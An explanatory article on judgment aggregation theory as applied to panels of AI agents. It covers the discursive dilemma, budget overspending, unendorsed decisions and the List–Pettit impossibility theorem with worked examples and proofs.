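# How groups of individually aligned AI agents can reach inconsistent or unendorsed decisions

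## What does it mean to combine the judgments of several AI agents?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can give consistent answers to connected questions when its members answer them differently. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and was first applied to courts, committees and governments. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are software systems, most of them now built on large language models, that make decisions or carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Developers often have several agents judge the same matter and merge their answers into a single decision. The merged answers can contradict one another even when each agent's own answers are consistent.

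### The release example

Suppose a company has three agents review a software change before customers receive it. The company's rule is "release if and only if the change is tested and authorised". Agent 1 concludes that the change meets both conditions, Agent 2 that it is tested but not authorised, and Agent 3 that it is authorised but not tested.

| | Tested? | Authorised? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
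| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent applies the rule correctly. Agent 1 favours release because it finds both conditions met, while Agents 2 and 3 oppose it because each finds one condition missing. But the majorities in the bottom row break the rule, so an engineer who looked only at those on testing and authorisation would ship the change, while one who looked only at the majority on release would hold it back.

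*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) sets out the standard vocabulary for such cases. A proposition is a statement that an agent can accept or reject. The table has three: "the change is tested" (p), "the change is authorised" (q) and "the company should release the change" (r). The agenda is the set of propositions, with their negations, on which the group must decide, here p, not-p, q, not-q, r and not-r. The company's rule, r if and only if p and q, is a fixed constraint that the group does not vote on. A set of answers is consistent only if all of them can be true together under that constraint.

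An agent's judgment set contains everything on the agenda that the agent accepts. Agent 1 has {p, q, r}, Agent 2 has {p, not-q, not-r} and Agent 3 has {not-p, q, not-r}. The list of judgment sets, one for each member, is the profile. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective judgment set; mathematically it is a function F from profiles to judgment sets. The bottom row of the table comes from proposition-wise majority, the rule that accepts each proposition if and only if more than half the members accept it. For n members with judgment sets J₁ to Jₙ and an agenda X:

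F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {x ∈ X : more than n/2 of the sets J₁, …, Jₙ contain x}

F yields {p, q, not-r} for the release profile. Any two of these propositions can be true together under the company's rule, but not all three.

The reason is how majorities overlap. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If one majority accepts a proposition and another accepts a second, some member accepts both, and because that member is consistent, the two propositions cannot contradict each other. Three majorities need not have any member in common. In the table, Agents 1 and 2 accept p, Agents 1 and 3 accept q, and Agents 2 and 3 accept not-r, but no agent is in all three majorities. List's general condition, which follows similar reasoning, is that majority voting can produce an inconsistent result if the agenda contains three or more propositions that are inconsistent together although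 every smaller subset of them is consistent.

Majority judgments can clash even without a rule from outside. List gives the example of a government that votes on three propositions: that it can afford a budget deficit, that it should spend more on health care if it can afford a deficit, and that it should spend more on health care. One third of the members accept all three. Another third accept only that a deficit is affordable, and the last third accept only the conditional. Two thirds therefore accept that a deficit is affordable, and two thirds accept the conditional, but two thirds reject more health spending. Theorists call this pattern, in which majority votes on each proposition produce an inconsistent set of judgments even though every member is consistent, the discursive dilemma.

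### From courts to a general theory

The problem of combining judgments came out of the study of courts. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) objected that legal theorists wrote about judging as if one judge did it alone, although appeal judges almost always sit in panels. They also distinguished preferences from judgments. If one child wants to see a film and another wants to play miniature golf, neither is wrong, because wanting something makes no claim on anybody else. Someone who makes a judgment, however, claims to be correct. When racing stewards disagree about whether one jockey improperly cut off another, at least one steward is mistaken, and the disagreement gives each of them a reason to look again. Agents that report whether a change is tested are making judgments in this sense.

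Near the end of the article, Kornhauser and Sager describe a criminal appeal. The defendant argues for reversal on two grounds: the police coerced his confession, and the court selected the jury improperly. Judge A accepts only the confession claim, Judge B accepts only the jury claim, and Judge C accepts neither. If the panel votes on each ground separately, both grounds lose by two votes to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges, deciding alone, would have reversed it. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result unfair to the defendant, but they granted that voting issue by issue might keep the law more coherent over many cases.

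In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager examined appeals that raise two or more issues. A court can count the judges' votes on the outcome, or it can count their votes on each issue and combine the results, and the two methods can lead to different verdicts. Kornhauser and Sager called this the "doctrinal paradox", a name that List traces to a 1992 article by Kornhauser. They argued that neither method is always better, and that judges should openly discuss which one to use and then vote on it in a "metavote".

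The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond the courtroom in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001). He imagined a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection is effective. One employee accepts both premises, one accepts only that the danger is serious, and one accepts only that the protection is effective, which is the same pattern of votes as in the release table. Pettit preferred the word "discursive" because the problem requires no legal doctrine, only a group that bases its judgments on reasons. He preferred "dilemma" because both of the group's options have drawbacks. It can let members vote on everything and risk holding inconsistent views, or insist on consistency and risk adopting a view that most members reject.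 Two familiar ways of making that choice are premise-based rules, under which the group votes on the reasons and deduces the conclusion, and conclusion-based rules, under which it votes only on the conclusion.

Pettit also described a version in which any one reason is enough. His employees will install a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that colleagues are doing their share. The criminal appeal of 1986 has the same form, since either ground would justify a reversal. So does a rule requiring a panel of agents to block a release if the change has a security flaw or a licensing problem. If one agent finds only a flaw, another finds only a licensing problem and a third finds neither, two of the three want to block the release, but neither reason has majority support.

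The formal theory dates from List and Pettit (2002). *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* represents propositions in logic and proves the first of several impossibility theorems, which shows that the problem is not limited to majority voting. The paper opens with a breach-of-contract case in which a court should find the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges vote the same way as the three agents in the release table. List and Pettit cite the 1993 article for this case, while List's later review credits the 1986 one and notes that Vacca published a similar example in 1921.

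List and Pettit also pointed out that the votes can take place at different times. A political party might resolve in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority. When it asks in September whether to reduce other spending, the earlier resolutions limit the answers it can consistently give, whatever its members now think. A group of agents that works from a shared record of past decisions faces the same constraint.

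Computer scientists were applying the theory to artificial agents before language models became common. Slavkovik (2016) wrote *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* for researchers who build multi-agent systems. In one of her examples, a program should recommend the film of *The Lord of the Rings* to a user who is over thirteen, has watched at least two other fantasy films and has not expressed dislike of the books. The program may collect these facts from different web sources, which may contradict one another. Slavkovik remarked that people usually avoid formal aggregation by talking until they reach some consensus, which artificial agents could not yet do. Agents built on language models can now talk to one another this way, and many systems have them do so.

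### Aligned agents and why they disagree

An agent is individually aligned if it sincerely holds a consistent judgment set within its principal's permissible set. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the permissible set contains all the judgment sets that satisfy the principal's rules. All three agents in the release example act for the company, and all three are individually aligned. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight complete sets of answers, and the company's rule permits four of them: yes to everything, no to everything, yes only to "tested", and yes only to "authorised". The majority's answers (yes, yes, no) are not among them.

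Grandi (2018) gives a general definition of these paradoxes in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*. Each member submits a ballot of yes-or-no answers, and a logical formula called the integrity constraint determines which ballots are rational. A paradox occurs when every ballot satisfies the constraint but the collective outcome does not. Grandi's first illustration uses the same three ballots as the release table. The set of ballots that satisfy the constraint is the formal counterpart of a permissible set.

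Human groups often have principals of this kind too. List and Pettit begin with committees and boards that an outside authority has charged with deciding according to set principles, such as promotions committees, trusts, and corporations that must follow policies their shareholders have endorsed. A promotions committee has to judge whether a candidate has the formal qualifications, has enough experience and is likely to work well with colleagues, and then whether to promote the candidate. It must also explain to somebody how these judgments fit together.

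"Aligned" has a narrow sense here. Writers on AI safety usually mean more by it, such as that a system's goals match what people intend or value, and that it keeps to those goals in unforeseen situations. An agent that is aligned in the narrow sense can be wrong about the facts (Agent 3 may have overlooked a test report), and its principal's rules may be foolish. The word "sincerely" excludes an agent that misreports its view to steer the vote, a possibility that Kornhauser and Sager also set aside when they analysed judges. The narrow definition rules out a faulty or dishonest member as an explanation, so any remaining contradiction must come from how the group combines its members' answers.

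Aligned agents can still disagree, and the simplest cause is that they have different information. *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) describes three smoke sensors in different parts of a room, one of which reports nothing because the smoke has not reached it yet. All three are working as designed. In the release example, Agent 2 may have checked the approvals register before the manager's signature appeared there, and Agent 3 may have searched a folder that did not contain the test results.

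Agents with the same evidence may also read the same instruction in different but reasonable ways. "Tested" could mean that the automated tests passed, or that a person tried the change on the machines that customers use. Human readers have the same difficulty. Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) built *DiscernBench*, a set of cases in which the right response to a request is to cooperate, refuse or escalate to a higher authority. They found that the line between refusing and escalating can depend on context, because someone who refuses a request may also report it, and they needed an extra convention for labelling such cases. Kornhauser and Sager give a more extreme example, in which three judges each try to keep the law coherent but disagree about what coherence requires. After a few cases, all three may regard the law they have made together as incoherent.

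The third cause is that agents may act for different principals. List and Pettit extend the workplace example by having employees also judge whether members could individually bear the lost pay, and employees in different circumstances can honestly disagree about that. Agents negotiating a shared purchase for several firms would face the same question about each firm's budget. Principals may also have different rules, in which case a collective decision can be permissible under one principal's rules but not another's. This is an ordinary conflict between rules. The discursive dilemma is more surprising because it can arise when every member accepts the same rule.

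The dilemma arises only when members disagree. If more than half of them share a judgment set, that set is also the result of the majority vote, whatever the others think. For three agents under the release rule, the contradiction occurs only when one agent accepts both conditions, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second.

### How AI systems combine judgments

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems in which language models solve problems together choose an answer by majority vote, a judge's decision, or consensus (no agent objects to the proposed answer). Almost all of these systems stop after a fixed number of rounds, which prevents endless discussion.

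The simplest case is a vote among copies of a model or closely related models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats majority voting as a standard method, in which several agents work on one problem, each returns its reasoning and a final answer, and the system takes the answer that most of them gave. Because related agents share much of their training, they often make the same mistake for similar reasons, and the vote then selects the wrong answer. Near-identical agents thus avoid the discursive dilemma, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Agents can also change their answers after reading one another's reasoning. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of three agents that first answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. After this exchange the majority answer becomes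 13, so the result depends on the round in which the system counts the votes.

A vote of this sort produces only one collective answer, so there is no other for it to contradict. Inconsistency becomes possible when the system also combines judgments on the reasons for that answer, or on several conditions that together decide what it does.

Panels of model judges can easily reach that point. Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and some replace the single grader with several. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites one example, *Replacing judges with juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024), which evaluates generated text with a panel of diverse models. The 2026 paper also cites work from the same year on how to combine the verdicts of model judges that are not independent of one another. If such a panel votes on whether an answer is accurate,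 whether it is safe, and whether it is acceptable, where "acceptable" means accurate and safe, its votes can follow the same pattern as the reviewers' votes in the release table. Diversity is the reason for having a panel, but it also makes the disagreement needed for this pattern more likely.

In other systems, an orchestrating model reads the agents' reports and writes the decision instead of counting votes. Sheshanarayana and Magar tested such a system on 2,400 cases derived from accident investigations and emergency-management records. One specialist agent checks whether a request violates policy, another looks for hidden harm, and a third asks whether the decision needs higher review. If they disagree, each sees the others' reports and may revise its own, and a final model then decides whether to cooperate, refuse or escalate. The specialists' recommendations conflicted in 27% of cases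 with the small Llama-3.2-3B model and in 84% with Qwen-2.5-32B. The other six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell in between. All eight are a generation or more behind the leading models of late 2026, and each went through the cases only once, so the exact rates may not carry over. The specialists received the same description of each case, so differences in evidence cannot explain their disagreements.

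In the release example, agents 1, 2 and 3 each judge every proposition, whereas here each specialist judges one condition and then recommends an action. The orchestrating model therefore receives incomplete judgment sets, and it has to decide both how the conditions bear on the action and how much weight to give each recommendation. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reproduces the prompts for a representative agent, a model in a similar position. One prompt includes the instruction to "synthesize the collective input of all agents into a single, coherent conclusion". The representative must respond to every agent and also be coherent, the two demands that Pettit showed can conflict, and the prompts don't specify which should take priority.

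## How can agents that each follow their principal's rules break them together?

Individually aligned agents can fail their principal as a group in two ways. Their collective judgments can contradict each other or break a rule that every agent obeyed, which is collective incoherence. The group can also make a decision that no agent accepts, which is an unendorsed decision. The release example shows only incoherence, since one agent favoured release. A check that catches one failure can miss the other.

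### A budget that every agent kept

Suppose a company can pay for at most two of three projects, all of which cost the same. It asks three agents which projects to fund and counts the votes on each project separately.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Number funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

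No agent proposes to overspend, but each of the three projects gets two of the three votes, so the company funds them all and goes over budget. De Haan (2018), in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation*, presents budget voting as a practical application of judgment aggregation and uses the same pattern of votes to show how majority voting can fail.

The budget rules out only one of the eight possible combinations, approving all three projects, and the majority picks that one. The budget lets each agent support at most two projects, but votes are counted separately for each project. The three agents have six votes between them, exactly enough to give each project the two it needs.

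Larger groups can overspend by more. If the budget covers k projects and each of n agents supports at most k, they cast at most kn votes. A project needs more than n/2 votes to win, so fewer than 2k projects can win. A group can approve as many as 2k − 1. For example, with a budget for five projects, nine agents choosing among nine projects can each support five, in a rotating pattern that gives every project five votes. Majority voting then funds all nine, at 1.8 times the budget.

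### An action that every agent opposes

Now suppose the company asks three agents whether to delete an old customer database. The company's rule allows deletion if and only if a backup exists, no running service uses the database, and the legal retention period is over. Each agent finds that a different condition fails.

| | Backup exists? | No service uses it? | Retention period over? | Delete? |
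|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority on each question | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Decision deduced from the conditions | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows show the two failures. Proposition-wise majority gives the incoherent result that all three conditions hold but the company should not delete the database, although all three agents support its answer on deletion. A premise-based rule gives consistent answers that satisfy the company's rule, but the company then deletes a database that all three agents wanted to keep.

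Software that compared the group's answers with the company's rule would catch the overspending in the budget example. It would find nothing wrong with the deduced decision to delete, because the group's answers on the conditions support that decision. Someone would have to look at what the individual agents concluded to notice the problem.

Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005) shows the same pattern in a court case. A defendant owes damages if and only if he had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused the harm by his negligence. Each of three judges rejects a different condition and so rejects damages, but the panel awards them if it votes on each condition separately. Nehring also describes a journal that accepts a paper if it is valid, novel and of significant interest. Three referees could all recommend rejection even though a majority finds that the paper meets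 each criterion. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit reaches the same result by adding a third question to his workplace example, whether the employees can bear the lost pay.

In the release example, one of the three agents supports the deduced decision. When approval requires two conditions and each passes by majority vote, at least one agent always supports approval, because any two majorities share a member. With a third condition, the group can approve something that no agent endorses.

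Assigning premises to specialists removes even this protection. Nehring notes that Dietrich and List had already found that a group can overrule its members' unanimous view when different experts decide different premises. This can happen with only two agents and two conditions. Suppose a software change may be released only if it has been tested and authorised, and one agent alone decides whether it was tested while another alone decides whether it was authorised. The first finds that it was tested but believes nobody authorised it, and the second finds that it was authorised but believes nobody tested it. The system combines their two answers and releases a change that both agents would have held back. Nehring shows that giving experts more weight on some premises than on others can often cause the same conflict.

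### The general form

Let P be the principal's permissible set and J₁ to Jₙ the judgment sets of individually aligned agents. The group breaks the principal's rules when the aggregation rule F takes it outside P:

J₁, …, Jₙ ∈ P, but F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∉ P

Grandi defines a paradox this way, with a logical formula in place of P. An unendorsed decision is instead a proposition d that belongs to F(J₁, …, Jₙ) but to none of the sets J₁ to Jₙ. The group's judgment set may still lie inside P, as it does when the group deduces that it should delete the database.

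Proposition-wise majority voting cannot produce an unendorsed answer to any single question, because it accepts a proposition only if more than half the members do, but its answers can be incoherent as a set. If the conditions are independent of one another, as in the deletion example, premise-based voting keeps the group's answers coherent by deducing the conclusion, but the group can reach a conclusion that no member accepts.

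A group can also break a rule that comes from the meaning of a word rather than from a principal. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) gives the example of sorting three items into classes. Agents that look for duplicate customer records do this kind of sorting. One agent concludes that records a and b belong to the same customer and c to someone else. Another matches only b and c, and a third matches all three. By majority, a matches b and b matches c, but a does not match c, which is impossible if "matches" means "belongs to the same customer". The paper also quotes Georges Guilbaud, who made the general point in 1952 that when questions are logically connected, "the rule of the majority may very well lead to a forbidden arrangement".

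### What the examples do not require

In these examples, every agent honestly reports its view, applies the principal's rule correctly and shares the principal's goals. An auditor who tested the agents one at a time would pass all of them.

In the budget example, the agents may simply value the projects differently, and none of them need be wrong about anything. The deletion example does require factual mistakes, at least if "backup" and the other words mean the same to every agent. For each condition, either the one agent that denied it is wrong or the two that accepted it are. The table therefore contains at least three wrong answers, although all three agents are individually aligned. An unendorsed decision is not necessarily a bad one, however. If all three conditions hold, the group is correct to approve the deletion and every agent is wrong to oppose it.

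Nehring points out that the conflict would remain even if the judges all knew one another's opinions, so the explanation can't be that the panel as a whole knew more than its members.

### Combinations that nobody chose

Political scientists have studied a problem in elections that is similar to the budget example. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) consider voters who answer yes or no to three propositions in a referendum. When each proposition is counted separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. An undated draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker illustrates this with thirteen voters who elect a president, a senator and a representative, each either a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R).

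| Ballot | DDD | DDR | DRD | DRR | RDD | RDR | RRD | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The Republican wins the presidency by seven votes to six, and Democrats win the other two offices by the same margin. The result is RDD, the only combination that nobody voted for. With four offices, the winning combination can receive no votes while its exact opposite receives the most. In one example with eleven voters, eight vote for three Democrats and one Republican, with two voters casting each of the four possible ballots of this kind. The other three vote for four Republicans. Democrats win every office by six to five, although nobody voted for four Democrats and the all-Republican ballot is the most common.

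The draft also reports a real case from November 1990, in which none of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County chose the winning combination of yes and no on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues point out that this is not very surprising, since there are over 268 million possible combinations. The results for three related proposals to borrow money for the environment are more telling. The county's majorities approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three.

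The group breaks no rule in these results, since voters may elect a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. Grandi shows how closely such cases are related to broken rules by taking the same thirteen ballots, for slightly different offices, and adding a rule that if a Republican wins the first office, a Republican must also win at least one of the others. All thirteen ballots follow this rule, but no voter chose the group's result, RDD, and it breaks the rule.

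Whenever every ballot obeys a rule and the outcome breaks it, nobody can have voted for that outcome. Conversely, if nobody voted for the outcome, one can always write a rule that the ballots obey and the outcome breaks, such as "choose one of the combinations on the ballots". But a rule written afterwards to fit the votes is not one that a principal gave. A group of agents that fills in a checklist of 28 unrelated questions will often return a set of answers that no agent gave. This is not a failure in itself, but it becomes one if the principal has forbidden the combination or cares about the answers as a whole.

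A combination can be popular even if no one voted for it, since a ballot records only a first choice. Brams and colleagues warn that voters may well like RDD better than the combinations that did receive votes. In the budget example, each agent might have been glad to see the third project funded too, if there had been enough money.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Ostrogorski's paradox is named after Moisey Ostrogorski, a Russian political scientist who criticised party government in a 1902 treatise. The paradox is that a party can win an election even though most voters disagree with it on most issues, or on every issue. The same can happen when agents choose a supplier. Suppose five agents compare suppliers A and B on price, security and customer support, and each backs the supplier it thinks is better on at least two of the three.

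| | Price | Security | Support | Supplier backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | B | B |
| Agent 2 | B | A | B | B |
| Agent 3 | B | B | A | B |
| Agent 4 | A | A | A | A |
| Agent 5 | A | A | A | A |
| Majority | A | A | A | B |

On each criterion, a majority of the agents prefers supplier A, but a majority votes for supplier B overall. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each prefer B on two of the three criteria, so they vote for B. Agents 4 and 5 prefer A on all three, but the size of their preference does not count in the final vote. This example is a strict version of the paradox that Grandi presents, with suppliers in place of parties.

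As in the deletion example, a fixed rule ties the last column to the others, and each agent follows the rule while the bottom row breaks it. But B is not an unendorsed choice, because three of the five agents back it. The rule "back the supplier that is better on most criteria" may also only be how each agent makes up its own mind. If the company never asked the group to follow it, buying from B breaks no rule, and the company has only learned that two ways of counting give different results. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, draws a similar distinction. In the discursive dilemma the collective result is logically inconsistent, while in Ostrogorski's paradox it depends on the level at which the votes are added up. Pigozzi argues that the two problems are still similar enough for the same procedure to handle both.

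### One principal or several

Even when all the agents work for one company under one rule, as in the deletion example, the same table of votes can record very different situations. Suppose the company tells its agents to answer "no" to any condition for which they have seen no proof. Each agent may have found two of the three relevant documents and missed a different one. Together they have all the proof they need, and the votes on the conditions give the answer that any of them would give with the full file. But Agent 2 may instead have answered "no" because it saw a payroll program read from the database that morning, while the other two checked an outdated list of services. The votes are the same, but in this case the majority has outvoted the only agent that knew about the danger.

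When agents for one principal share their evidence, their disagreement may disappear, which would also remove the paradox. Nehring notes that members with weak private evidence may all oppose a project at first and all support it once they have pooled what they know. But sharing does not guarantee agreement, and both failures can still occur if the agents continue to disagree.

When there are several principals, each agent has its own permissible set. Suppose three firms jointly decide which of three projects to fund. Firm A forbids its agent to support project 3, firm B forbids project 2 and firm C forbids project 1. The agents vote as in the budget table, each supporting the two projects its firm allows. Each project wins a majority, so the group funds all three and breaks every firm's rule, although no firm limited the number of projects. Grandi's definition assumes one rule for everybody,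 but it covers this case if P contains every judgment set that at least one principal permits. Each agent's set is then in P, but funding all three projects is not, because no principal permits it.

Unendorsed decisions also remain possible. Suppose three firms own the database together, and their contract permits deletion only if all three conditions hold. Each firm cares about a different condition, and its agent checks that one most strictly. If each agent finds that only its own firm's condition fails, the two less concerned agents outvote the most concerned one on every condition, and the group again approves the deletion. This requires the firms to have agreed on how the conditions determine the action. Without such an agreement, the agents must vote on deletion directly, and a majority vote cannot approve an action that every agent rejects.

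Having several principals removes one safeguard. If all the agents serve a principal that forbids project 3, none of them votes for it and the majority cannot fund it, but if only firm A forbids it, the other two agents can fund it against A's rule. The argument from overlapping majorities also weakens. When every agent follows a rule such as "never fund both 1 and 2", the group cannot fund both, because some agent would have to be in both majorities and break the rule itself. But if that agent works for a firm without the rule, it can vote for both projects without breaking any rule of its own firm.

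An ordinary conflict between principals' rules may have no solution. If firm A requires project 1 and firm B forbids it, every possible decision breaks someone's rule, and changing how the agents' votes are combined cannot help. The three firms with one ban each can all be satisfied, but only by funding nothing.

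## Which decision procedures do the impossibility theorems rule out?

List and Pettit proved that changing the threshold in proposition-wise majority voting, for example to two-thirds or unanimity, cannot solve the problem. If the agenda contains two separate propositions, p and q, and their conjunction "p and q", no rule that treats all agents alike and all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers. Later theorists dropped the demand for equal treatment and found that, on many agendas, voting question by question then guarantees such answers only if the group always adopts the judgments of one particular member.

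### What List and Pettit require of a rule

The theorem concerns an aggregation rule F for n ≥ 2 agents. A judgment set is complete if it contains either the proposition or its negation for every question on the agenda. The value Jᵢ(x) is 1 if agent i accepts proposition x and 0 if it does not.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of complete and consistent judgment sets | F is defined for every profile (J₁, …, Jₙ) in which each Jᵢ is complete and consistent |
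| Anonymity | It makes no difference which agent holds which judgment set | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J_σ(1), …, J_σ(n)) for every reordering σ of the agents |
| Systematicity | Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which agents accept it, and in the same way for every proposition | There is a single function f such that, for every profile and every x, x ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) if and only if f(J₁(x), …, Jₙ(x)) = 1 |
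| Collective rationality | The group's answers are complete and consistent | For every profile, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) is a complete and consistent judgment set |

List and Pettit also require deductive closure, which means that the group accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts. They need this requirement because they call a set consistent as long as it never contains both a proposition and its negation. If "consistent" instead means that all the propositions can be true together, closure follows from completeness and consistency. A complete set that left out one of its own consequences would contain the negation of that consequence, so its propositions could not all be true together.

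They regarded universal domain as hardly open to dispute and anonymity as compelling, but admitted that systematicity is demanding. Under systematicity, if two votes out of three are enough to accept "the change is tested", two votes must also be enough to accept "the company should release the change", and enough to accept "the company should not release the change". A company that wants to require more votes for releasing a change than for holding it back must therefore give up systematicity.

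Many rules meet the first three requirements, including majority voting, a two-thirds threshold, a unanimity rule, and a rule that always accepts the less popular answer. The theorem shows that all of them fail the fourth.

### The proof

An example agenda contains p, q, "p and q", and their negations. As in the release example, p can stand for "tested", q for "authorised", and "p and q" for the decision to release.

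Suppose a rule meets all four requirements. By systematicity, the group's answer on a proposition depends only on which agents accept it. By anonymity, only the number of those agents matters. If two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must therefore accept both or reject both.

Now let n be odd and at least three. One agent accepts both p and q, a second accepts only p, and a third accepts only q. That leaves an even number of agents, n − 3. Let half of these accept both p and q, and the other half reject both. For five agents the profile looks like this:

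| | p | q | p and q | not (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 5 | no | no | no | yes |
| Supporters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each agent is consistent. Agents 1 and 2 accept p, and so do half of the remaining n − 3 agents, so p has 2 + (n − 3)/2 = (n + 1)/2 supporters. By the same count, q and "not (p and q)" also have (n + 1)/2 supporters each. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three.

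If the group accepts all three propositions, it holds that p is true, that q is true, and that they are not both true, which is a contradiction. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept their negations, so it holds that p is false, that q is false, and that both are true, which is also a contradiction. These are the only two possibilities, so no rule can meet all four requirements.

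Different rules fail in different ways on the three-vote count in the table. Majority voting accepts p, q and "not (p and q)". The perverse minority rule accepts the negations of all three. A rule that requires four votes out of five accepts nothing, so the company gets no answer on whether the change is tested or authorised, or whether to release it.

The proof is shorter for an even number of agents. If half accept "p and q" and half reject it, the proposition and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both, which is contradictory, or neither, which is incomplete. This step works for any single question and doesn't depend on logical connections between propositions. List and Pettit point out that ties don't explain the theorem as a whole, because they never occur in an odd group with complete judgments. But a company that runs four reviewers has to break ties. It can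 give one agent a casting vote, which violates anonymity, or use a default such as "do not release", which violates systematicity because it favours one answer over its negation.

List and Pettit note that similar theorems hold for logical connectives other than conjunction, so the impossibility also arises for rules of the form "block the release if there is a security flaw or a licensing problem."

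The proof shows that every such rule fails on at least one profile, but not that any real group of agents will ever produce that profile. How often such profiles occur depends on how the agents' judgments are distributed, and the theorem assumes nothing about that distribution. The theorem also has no bearing on whether a group's answers are true, since consistent answers can all be wrong.

### When majority voting is safe

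Majority voting always gives consistent results on some agendas, and a principal can often recognise these agendas from the form of its own rules. A minimal inconsistent set is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, but can be if any one of them is removed. In the release example, {tested, authorised, do not release} is a minimal inconsistent set with three members, and {not tested, release} is one with two. When the number of agents is odd and at least three, proposition-wise majority voting is consistent on every profile if and only if no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members.

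The reason follows from an inequality that Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, derive for voting thresholds in general. Suppose the group accepts a proposition x whenever at least mₓ of the n agents accept it. Then up to n − mₓ agents can reject x without stopping the group from accepting it. The group can never accept all of a minimal inconsistent set Y if and only if these harmless rejections add up to less than n:

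Σ (n − mₓ) < n, where the sum runs over the propositions x in Y

If the sum is less than n, the group cannot accept all of Y. There would be fewer rejections than agents, so at least one agent would have rejected nothing in Y and would therefore accept an inconsistent set, which is impossible because every agent is consistent. If the sum is n or more, the group can accept all of Y even though every agent is consistent. This happens when each agent rejects one member of Y and the rejections are spread so that no member receives too many to be accepted. Since Y is minimal, each agent can consistently accept the rest of it.

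Under majority voting with an odd number n of agents, the group accepts a proposition if at most (n − 1)/2 agents reject it. If every agent is consistent, each rejects at least one proposition in any inconsistent set, so the group can accept the whole set only if its propositions receive at least n rejections in total. Two accepted propositions can receive at most n − 1, so the group never accepts an inconsistent pair. Three can receive up to 3(n − 1)/2, which is at least n when there are three or more agents, so the group can accept three propositions that are consistent in pairs but inconsistent together.

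In the budget example, where the company can pay for two of three projects, the only minimal inconsistent set is {fund 1, fund 2, fund 3}. With three agents, a project passes even if one agent rejects it, so all three pass if each agent rejects a different one. If the money covered only one project, any two projects would exceed the budget, every minimal inconsistent set would be a pair, and majority voting could never overspend. Whether majority voting can overspend also depends on the projects' prices. Suppose the budget is 100 and the projects cost 80, 30 and 30. The company can't fund the expensive project with either of the cheap ones, so every unaffordable combination contains an unaffordable pair. The majority therefore stays within budget as long as each agent's own choices do.

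Grandi gives an equivalent test for rules written as logical formulas. Any such rule can be rewritten as a list of clauses, each joining simple statements with "or". Majority voting can never break the rule if and only if the rule can be written with at most two statements in each clause. "If customers receive the change, testers have received it" passes because it means "customers have not received it or testers have". "Never fund both 1 and 2" also passes. A principal can combine any number of such rules. The release rule fails because it needs a clause with three statements, "not tested, or not authorised, or release".

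A developer can do this check by hand for three or four conditions, but it is much harder for large agendas. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) studies how hard it is to decide whether an agenda is safe, meaning that consistent members can never produce an inconsistent result. For the classes of rules the paper considers, this problem is typically in a complexity class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems, for which nobody has found a fast general method.

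### When only a dictator is left

Dropping anonymity, the requirement to treat all agents alike, helps very little on its own, though a designer of AI systems may see no reason to keep it if one model is better than the others. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) shows that on agendas such as p, q, "p and q", any rule that satisfies universal domain, systematicity and collective rationality must be a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. In a dictatorship the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed agent, and in an inverse dictatorship it always adopts the opposite judgments. A conjunction on the agenda rules out inverse dictatorships too, because if the agent accepts p and rejects both q and "p and q", the group would have to reject p and accept "p and q", which is inconsistent.

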